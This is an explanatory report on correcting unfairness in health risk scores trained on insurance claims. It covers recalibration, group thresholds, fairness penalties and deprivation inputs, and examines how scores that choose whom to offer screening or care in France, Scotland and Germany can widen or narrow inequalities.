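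Their tool for tracing the causes of gaps was right in all 144 cases when they gave it the correct variables standing in for group membership. When they gave it the wrong variables, it missed the cause in all 48 cases where the model was responsible, and it produced no warning. These results concern the audit method, not real patients. But the same mistake would be easy to make with French claims, where dental visits may indicate income and nobody has a full list of such indicators.

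### Recalibrating by group

The simplest correction adjusts the level of the scores in each group. If the odds of falling ill in a group are twice what the score predicts, the developer doubles the predicted odds for everyone in that group. A risk of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) becomes 9.5%, and a risk of 20% (1 to 4) becomes 33%. More people in the group now cross the threshold, but their order stays the same, and so does the AUC within the group.

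This corrects a score that is too high or too low for a whole group, if the labels are right and the group has enough cases to measure the error. It would fix the Korean score's predictions for people aged 65 to 69, which were still too high after a single adjustment for everyone.

Adjusting a risk score the same way for everyone can make its errors less equal across groups. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, a uniform recalibration improved the overall match between predicted and observed risk but widened the differences in calibration between groups. The differences were largest by sex and by residential instability, a measure of marginalisation.

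Recalibrating risk scores separately for each group does not reliably equalise error rates. When Roy and colleagues tried it on their synthetic data, calibration improved, but the gap in error rates shrank in only 19 of 48 runs.

Recalibration can make a group's risk scores less accurate if its illnesses go unrecorded more often than other groups'. In the earlier example of towns with few doctors, recalibration lowered the score from 7.5% to 6%, although the true risk was 10%.

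### Separate thresholds

A developer can instead leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for flagging people in each group. The software tries different combinations of thresholds and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors while holding the gap between groups below a set limit. Sometimes no pair of thresholds gives equal rates. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* explains that the software can then mix thresholds at random, so that chance decides whether it flags some people.

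In the synthetic tests by Roy and colleagues, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, by 28.5 percentage points on average. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) used data from real patients to test three corrections on models that predict whether people will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. One gave some patients more weight in training, another added a fairness constraint, and the third used separate thresholds. All three made the models' results more equal, but a trade-off between fairness and error rates remained.

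A related method changes only the decisions close to the threshold. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* describes a version for scores within, say, 5 points of the threshold. In that range, people in the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and people in the advantaged group get the unfavourable one. Another method keeps the scores calibrated but can equalise only one kind of error. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* uses it to equalise false negative rates, because the priority is to miss fewer people at risk.

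Separate thresholds change who gets help but do not improve the score. They suit a service that can handle extra false alarms in a group whose scores are bunched near the average. If the number of places is fixed, the service may find far fewer future patients. In the earlier example with 300 calls, equalizing false negative rates meant finding about 117 future patients instead of 150.

A separate threshold for poor people would also be hard to apply in France, because the insurer would have to know who is poor when it decides whom to call. EDP-Santé can be used to detect a gap between income groups, but it has no income data for the 95% of the population it doesn't cover. The insurer would have to rely on top-up insurance or the deprivation index instead, and poor people whom these measures miss would get the ordinary threshold.

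### Fairness constraints during training

A third approach builds fairness into the training itself. The model normally looks for the predictions with the smallest error. The developer adds a penalty for differences between groups, so that the model now minimises:

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

When λ is 0, the model ignores the difference, and as λ grows, it sacrifices more accuracy to reduce it.

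In the broadest early test, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models in 25 settings, with six kinds of penalty at ten strengths each. They used records from Stanford's hospitals and an American intensive care unit, and insurance claims for about 8 million hospital patients. The outcomes included long stays, readmissions and deaths.

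Without any penalty to equalise error rates, the Stanford model for 30-day readmission had an AUC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, although it was well calibrated for all three groups. Adding such penalties made the models worse for every group in nearly every setting and usually worsened calibration too. Stronger penalties did more harm. In one case, the strongest penalty widened the gap between men and women it was meant to close.

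There were exceptions. In the Stanford readmission model, one type of penalty, which pushes groups towards the same spread of scores whether or not their members fall ill, raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The researchers also note that their penalties may exaggerate the losses compared with strict limits on the difference. The largest of the three databases, the insurance claims, had no data on ethnicity, so the researchers could test only age and sex there.

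Studies of payments to insurers have found much smaller losses. In the United States, private insurers receive more money for members who are likely to cost more. If the payment formula underestimates a group's costs, insurers have a reason to design plans that discourage those people from enrolling. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, studied this problem for people with mental illness or addiction, using claims from 100,000 privately insured Americans. Their methods improved fairness for this group by as much as 98% and reduced overall fit by about 4%.

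Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, used the claims of 4.4 million people in Medicare to set a spending target for each minority. The target was an estimate of what its members would spend if they used care like white members of the same age, sex and county with the same number of diagnoses. For Black members, it was about $1,200 a year above actual spending. The original formula predicted $691 more than they spent, so its predictions had to rise by another $518 to reach the target. The increases needed for other groups were $513 for Hispanic members, $604 for Asian members and $300 for Native Americans.

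They then added these extra amounts to the predictions in two ways. One method gave every member of a group the same extra sum and took a flat amount, which works out at about $68, from every white member. The other method, a constraint, raised the payments for illnesses more common in the minority groups until each group's average reached its target. The constraint generally sent more money to members in poorer counties than the flat sums did.

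Neither method cost much accuracy. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the new ones explained at least 12.6%.

This is consistent with the losses in the 2020 study, because the payment formula only had to get each group's average right, which is easier. Individual spending varies so much (the standard deviation is $18,581) that moving a group's average by $500 hardly affects the fit. The penalties in the 2020 study were meant to make whole distributions of scores match, which limits a model's ability to separate the sick from the healthy much more.

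The Medicare result is about how much money insurers receive, not which patients get care. Adding $518 to every Black member's prediction would not help a doctor find the sickest Black members. The researchers also acknowledge that insurers might not spend the extra money on the people it was meant for.

The original formula already predicted more than members spent for every minority except Native Americans, so a correction based on recorded spending would have cut the payments. Reitsma and colleagues suspected that poor access to care was keeping spending low, so their method, unlike most corrections, raised the payments further above recorded spending. But the targets still depend on recorded diagnoses, so the extra payments are too small if doctors miss more illness in minority patients. Group membership is also uncertain, because an algorithm inferred some people's ethnicity.

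### Adding deprivation or ethnicity to the score

Some heart disease risk scores directly account for social differences. QRISK3, which GPs in England use to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, includes the patient's ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. New Zealand's equations, published in 2018, do the same for five-year risk. Both come from patients' GP records linked to other health data, not from insurance claims.

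New Zealand's equations group areas into fifths by deprivation, and risk rises by about 10% with each step to a more deprived fifth. Over all four steps, it rises by about 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). A woman with a 4% risk in the least deprived fifth would have a risk of about 5.9% in the most deprived, even if her age, blood pressure and smoking were the same. With a threshold of 5%, a doctor would offer her treatment only if she lived in the most deprived fifth.

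This corrects a score that gives two people the same risk because their records match, when one is in more danger for reasons the records leave out. Those reasons could include diet, housing and stress at work, which a score without social inputs can miss. SCORE2, a European score for heart disease, adjusts for the average risk in four groups of countries but not for a patient's own circumstances. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, Dutch studies found that it performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

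Whether the extra input helps depends on the label. Most heart attacks are recorded by a hospital or on a death certificate, so a higher recorded rate in poor areas probably reflects a higher true risk. A diagnosis of diabetes depends much more on access to a doctor. A diabetes model that used the number of doctors in a patient's town might give lower scores to patients in towns with few doctors, because people there are rarely diagnosed.

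Another danger is that a score can turn past differences in outcomes into a reason to offer some patients less choice, even if those differences were real. This happened with an American score that doctors used to estimate whether a woman who had had a caesarean could safely give birth vaginally the next time. From 2007 it included race and ethnicity, and it predicted less success for Black and Hispanic women. Chakradeo and colleagues report that its use steered these women disproportionately towards further caesareans, even though the difference in outcomes probably came from income, education and insurance. The score's developers removed race and ethnicity in 2021.

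In France, a developer could add the deprivation index to a score for people on the mainland. This might correct the average predicted risk in poor municipalities. It would probably do little about the 3.8-point gap in AUC, because AUC measures how well the model ranks poor people against each other, and many of them live in similar places and would get a similar adjustment.

### What the corrections can't recover

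None of these methods can separate people whose records look the same. In the previous section's opening example, 100 people with a 50% risk had records like those of 800 people with a 5% risk, so the score gave all 900 a risk of 10%.

Recalibration would not change that figure, because 10% is the correct average. A lower threshold would flag all 900, or a random selection of them. A fairness constraint could equalize the two groups by making the other group's scores less accurate. Adding area deprivation to the model would raise or lower all 900 scores together if everyone lived in equally deprived areas. The model needs new information about the 100, such as psychiatric visits that researchers can't currently link, or conditions patients report themselves.

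The corrections also define errors by the recorded label. Equalising false negative rates therefore equalises them only among patients with a recorded illness, and the score can still miss more sick people in a group that doctors diagnose less often. Fixing that requires a better label, as with the American cost algorithm, or an outside measure of how much illness the records leave out. For diabetes, a survey could provide that measure by testing the blood sugar of a random sample of people, including those who never see a doctor.

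## What happens when the score decides who is offered care?

A risk score helps people only when someone acts on it. Scotland's health service has used SPARRA scores since 2006 to help GPs plan patients' care and to estimate future demand (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024, *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*).

A better model can give a GP a more useful list of high-risk patients. Liley and colleagues compared the 50,000 people who scored highest on version 3 of SPARRA with the 50,000 who scored highest on version 4. Version 4's list included about 4,000 more people who went on to have an emergency admission. But the GP still decides whom to contact, so a patient with a high score can go without being told about it.

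### Predictions and simple rules in use today

France's national insurer still relies mostly on simple rules, such as age bands for cancer screening. According to *Équité et performance prédictive du ciblage des campagnes de prévention*, an internship offer from DREES and Inria, the insurer also uses claims to find people for some programmes, including Sophia, which supports people with diabetes.

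In April 2026, French GPs began to receive a dashboard that shows which of their patients are due for diabetes screening, based on age, ALD status and the last fasting glucose test in the reimbursement data. This rule treats missing care very differently from a predictive score. Denis, who has undiagnosed diabetes, has had no recent glucose test, so the dashboard would show him as overdue if he still has a GP. A score trained on recorded diagnoses would probably give him a low risk because he has so few claims.

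The insurer delivers personalised prevention through Mon espace santé, an online portal where people can keep medical documents, answer health questionnaires and receive messages. The portal has sent messages adapted to each user's profile since 2024, according to an annex to the French social security budget bill, *PLFSS 2026* (2025). The internship offer describes these campaigns as based mainly on patients' questionnaire answers, but also on reimbursement data. No model like BEHRT-SNDS seems to be used to choose the recipients yet.

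Since March 2024, section 25b of Book V of the German Social Code has allowed sickness funds, which provide the country's public health insurance, to use claims to warn their members about health risks. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg (2025), a consumer advice centre, says that funds may look for risks including cancers, rare diseases and dangers from medicines, and that they may use AI. It also warns members that claims data can be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

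By the end of 2025, 15 funds had carried out 27 projects and contacted about 1.5 million people, according to *Erste Erkenntnisse zur datengestützten Erkennung individueller Gesundheitsrisiken* (2026), a summary by the funds' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband. About 1.3 million of them were told about a recommended vaccination. A fund can choose whom to contact about vaccination with a simple rule based on age, illness and past vaccinations. Four smaller projects contacted about 58,000 people about risks such as type 2 diabetes and osteoporosis. The association doesn't report how many projects used a predictive model.

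### What the law requires

The French health ministry's *Décret no 2024-468* (2024) sets the rules for Mon espace santé. Those responsible for a campaign must write selection rules that are suited and proportionate to its aim, and use only the data they need. They must also explain the automated processing to users, who can refuse some or all of the messages. The decree does not require anyone to check whether the selection rules work equally well for rich and poor.

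German funds must inform members before analysing their data, and members can object. About 17,600 people objected, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 members of the funds involved. So few objections can hardly affect who is in the data, but they don't show that the other members read the notice. The law may change again. In May, the G-BA, the committee that decides what German public insurance covers, reviewed a draft that contains new provisions on section 25b (G-BA, 2026).

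### Age bands or scores?

An age band is crude, but it doesn't depend on a person's access to care. Lucas, who hasn't seen a doctor for four years, will qualify for screening at 50 like everyone else, whereas a score based on his claims might leave him out.

People of the same age can have very different risks. In Scotland's whole-population routine data, Liley and colleagues found that 20-year-olds in the most deprived tenth of areas had similar emergency admission rates to 70-year-olds in the three least deprived tenths. A programme to prevent emergency admissions that invited everyone aged 70 or over would include these 70-year-olds but leave out the 20-year-olds.

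*A decision analysis model for colorectal cancer screening* (2025) criticises France on similar grounds for limiting bowel cancer screening to ages 50 to 74. In one of its examples, a man in that age range exercises, doesn't smoke and has no diabetes or high blood pressure. The model would give him lower priority than another man who isn't invited because of his age.

Haugomat and colleagues estimated how much better a service could find future lung cancer patients with their 300-number model than with age and sex alone. If a service targeted just enough people to find 10% of future patients using age and sex, it would find 25% by targeting the same number of people with the model. To find half of all future patients, it would have to target 30% fewer people with the model.

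These results describe the same model, but the first sounds much more impressive. The score's advantage is largest when a service can reach only a few people. If a service would need to target 200,000 people by age and sex to find half of the patients, it would still need to target 140,000 with the model.

Age and sex alone are also a weak baseline. Lung cancer screening programmes normally select people by their smoking history as well, which the SNDS doesn't contain. France is running an experiment called Impulsion that should lead to its first organised lung cancer screening by 2030, according to a committee record from the Assemblée nationale. Comparing the score with a rule based on age and smoking would be more useful for that programme.

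The estimate also comes from past records, not from a trial. The "patients found" are people the model would have flagged before a hospital diagnosed their cancer, so we don't know how many would have lived longer with an earlier scan. Haugomat and colleagues acknowledge that large models of this kind have had no clinical impact so far.

The researchers also did not report the lung cancer results by income. Suppose there are 500 future patients in a richer group and 500 in a poorer one, and age and sex alone would find 50 in each. A model that finds 2.5 times as many in total might find 140 in the richer group and 110 in the poorer. That is more than twice as many in both groups, but the share of patients found would now be 6 percentage points higher in the richer group.

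Scores may add less to France's existing screening programmes. Cervical, breast and bowel cancer, which all have organised screening, were among the cancers that the French models predicted worst. Lung cancer, which has no such programme yet, was easier to predict.

### Comparing the two methods in France

DREES and Inria planned to compare scores and rules by whom each method selects, whether it identifies future patients equally early in every social group, and who then attends. The comparison still seems to be unpublished.

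Early identification matters because a score can find the same share of patients in two groups but give one group much less warning. Suppose two women are diagnosed with cancer in December. One has seen her GP about pain since March, so her score rises in the spring. The other first sees a doctor in November. A score calculated in late November may flag both women, but one from May can flag only the first.

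Predictions generally become less accurate over longer periods. Haugomat and colleagues' 300-number model had a stratified AUC of 0.85 for death within three months and 0.79 for death within two years. Researchers therefore need to compare groups at several points before diagnosis.

Another question in the French plan is whether researchers could adjust the model so that equal shares of each social group attend screening. This goes further than equalising the score's errors. If half of those invited in one group attend, but only a quarter in another, the second group needs twice as many invitations to screen the same number of people. The extra invitations would go to people with lower scores, who have less to gain on average.

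### Who answers the invitation?

Equal invitations often don't lead to equal care. DREES (2026) cites average participation of 31% in France's organised bowel cancer screening between 2016 and 2020. Screening also varies widely by place. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *De la naissance au grand âge, les inégalités de santé demeurent* reports that 85% of men aged 50 to 74 in Mayotte had never had bowel cancer screening, compared with 47% in mainland France.

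The share of future patients who get screened depends on both the score and their response:

share screened = share flagged × share of flagged patients who attend

Suppose a score flags 70% of future patients in a richer group and 60% in a poorer one. If 50% of those flagged in the richer group and 30% of those flagged in the poorer group attend, the programme screens 35% of the richer group's future patients and 18% of the poorer group's.

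Making the score equally good for both groups would raise the poorer group's figure only from 18% to 21%, while making attendance equal would raise it to 30%. In this example, an evening clinic or a call from someone who speaks the patient's language could do more for fairness than a better model.

Few of the people contacted by funds in Germany have taken up the recommended care, about 110,000 out of 1.5 million, or roughly 7%. In one project on bowel cancer, just over a quarter of those contacted accepted advice, but only about 7% had a colonoscopy and 5% a stool test. GKV-Spitzenverband concludes that the warnings can prompt people to seek care, which is plausible. But its summary has no comparison group, so some might have sought care anyway. It also gives no results by income or education, so we can't tell whether the warnings reached the people who needed them most.

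The French portal adds another step at which people can drop out, because a message there does little to help someone who never logs in. By autumn 2025, more than 21 million people, or nearly one in three, had activated their profile. The government has about 3,000 volunteers who help people use the portal. They reach more than 100,000 people a year, but over 40 million people have not activated a profile.

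DREES and Inria planned to estimate attendance from existing campaigns. They assumed that people with the same characteristics would respond the same way if a model replaced the rule. This assumption makes the study possible without a new campaign, but it may be wrong. A woman who gets a letter because she has turned 50 might react differently to one that warns her of a high risk. The warning could persuade her to attend or frighten her away, and the effect might differ between social groups. A trial that randomly assigned people to one letter or the other could test the assumption.

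### When help makes people look healthy

A successful programme can also bias the data used to train the next version of its score. If a nurse's visits keep a frail man out of hospital, his record is labelled 0, meaning no admission. A model trained on that record will learn that people like him are at low risk, although he stayed well only because of the visits.

This can affect groups differently. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have a 40% risk of an emergency admission. Nurses call everyone with a score above 30%, and their help prevents half of the admissions among people who accept it. The next year's records will show:

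recorded risk = risk without help × (1 − share who accept × share of admissions prevented)

| | Most people accept help | Few people accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without help | 40% | 40% |
| Share who accept help | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded risk with help | 24% | 36% |
| Nurses call them after retraining | No | Yes |

Developers might retrain the model on these records without including data on who had help. If the model can tell the groups apart, the first group's score falls to 24%, and the nurses stop calling its members, even though those members are as frail as before. The second group gains nothing, because the nurses were already calling its members. The programme prevented 200 of the 800 expected admissions in the first year, but it prevents only 40 after retraining.

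Without the nurses' calls, the first group's admissions rise again. Retraining the model again would return the group's score to 40% and the nurses would resume calling, so the group could gain and lose help repeatedly.

Screening can push scores in the opposite direction, because it adds diagnoses to the records. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people in each group have a cancer without symptoms, and screening detects it in everyone who attends. If 60% of one group attend and 30% of the other, the records will show six cancers per 1,000 people in the first group and three in the second. A model trained on these records would give the first group higher scores, so more invitations would go to the group that already attends more. The missed cancers will enter the records later if they cause symptoms, which should narrow the difference.

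Something similar may already affect French data. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'état de santé des Français est marqué par les inégalités sociales* reports a DREES finding that better-off people more often receive treatment for breast and prostate cancer. DREES suggests this may be partly because they get screened more often.

### How to retrain a score safely

The simplest precaution is not to retrain the model. Public Health Scotland calculated new SPARRA scores every month from 2013 to 2023 without retraining version 3, and it plans to use version 4 in the same way. Liley and colleagues tested this approach by training a model once and applying it to later data, and its accuracy did not fall significantly over three years.

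Replacing the model brings the problem back. The researchers trained version 4 on admissions from 2016 to 2018, when GPs could already see version 3 scores. If GPs kept some high-scoring patients out of hospital, version 4 will underestimate how likely those patients are to be admitted without help. The effect is probably limited. Liley and colleagues calculate that if 20% of admissions were avoidable and GPs had prevented all of them, a patient with a 50% risk would still have had a recorded risk of 40%.

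Developers can also record who received help and account for it when they retrain the model. This works only if the records are good, and a claims database may not include a GP's phone call.

The Vallejos Group, which helped to develop version 4, has studied another option, a hold-out set. The health service calculates no scores for some randomly chosen patients, so the scores can't change their care, and developers train the next model on these patients' data. But some of these patients might miss help that would have kept them well, so the researchers also examine whether using a hold-out set is ethical and whether patients should have to consent.

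A small hold-out set may also contain too few people from minorities. If Scotland set aside 2% of the 4.8 million people in version 4's data, a group that made up 1% of the population would have about 960 people in the set. At the average rate of 9%, only about 86 of them would have an emergency admission or die within a year. The Korean Medical Aid group had about as few cases, and the margin of error for a false negative rate there was about 10 percentage points.

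A hold-out set would also help show whether the programme works. Liley and colleagues found that very high SPARRA scores tend to fall over time. A nurse who visits the highest-risk patients will therefore often see their scores fall even if the visits do nothing. Comparing these patients with similar ones in the hold-out set would show the difference the score and the visits made.

### Could scores reduce health inequalities?

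Haugomat and colleagues conclude that using risk scores to decide who is offered care could either widen or narrow health inequalities. Inequalities could widen if services target well-off people more accurately, or narrow if services find people whose risk is high because they are cut off from care.

Whether poorer or better-off people are offered more care depends partly on the disease. In France, lung cancer treatment is more common among poorer people, so a reasonably accurate score should direct more scans to them. Recorded breast and prostate cancers are more common among better-off people, and a score trained on those records could direct even more screening to people who already get it.

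Some evidence from lung cancer screening supports the hopeful view. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) calculated the effect of using risk models to choose who is screened. Every deprivation group benefited, and the most deprived fifth benefited most. On the study's scale of net benefit, the gap between the most and least deprived fifths fell from 42 without screening to 38 or less with one of the models.

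The models in that study selected just under 5% of people. Limiting screening to 3% or 1% created a trade-off between the benefit to everyone and the benefit to the most deprived fifth. A programme with few scanners may therefore have to choose between them.

The result also depends on which signals a score uses. Haugomat and colleagues' lung cancer model relied heavily on painkillers, antibiotics and drugs that open the airways, and on visits to nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists. Few of the patients had seen a lung specialist. The researchers think some were being treated for a cough or pain before anyone suspected cancer. A score could get these people to a specialist sooner, including poorer people who would otherwise wait longest.

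A claims-based score would do much less for a man who ignores his cough and sees no doctor. An invitation based on his age could still reach him, so a health service might keep inviting people by age and use the score only to decide who gets an extra call. *The algorithmic prevention*, a French review, also expects prediction to complement programmes for the general population.
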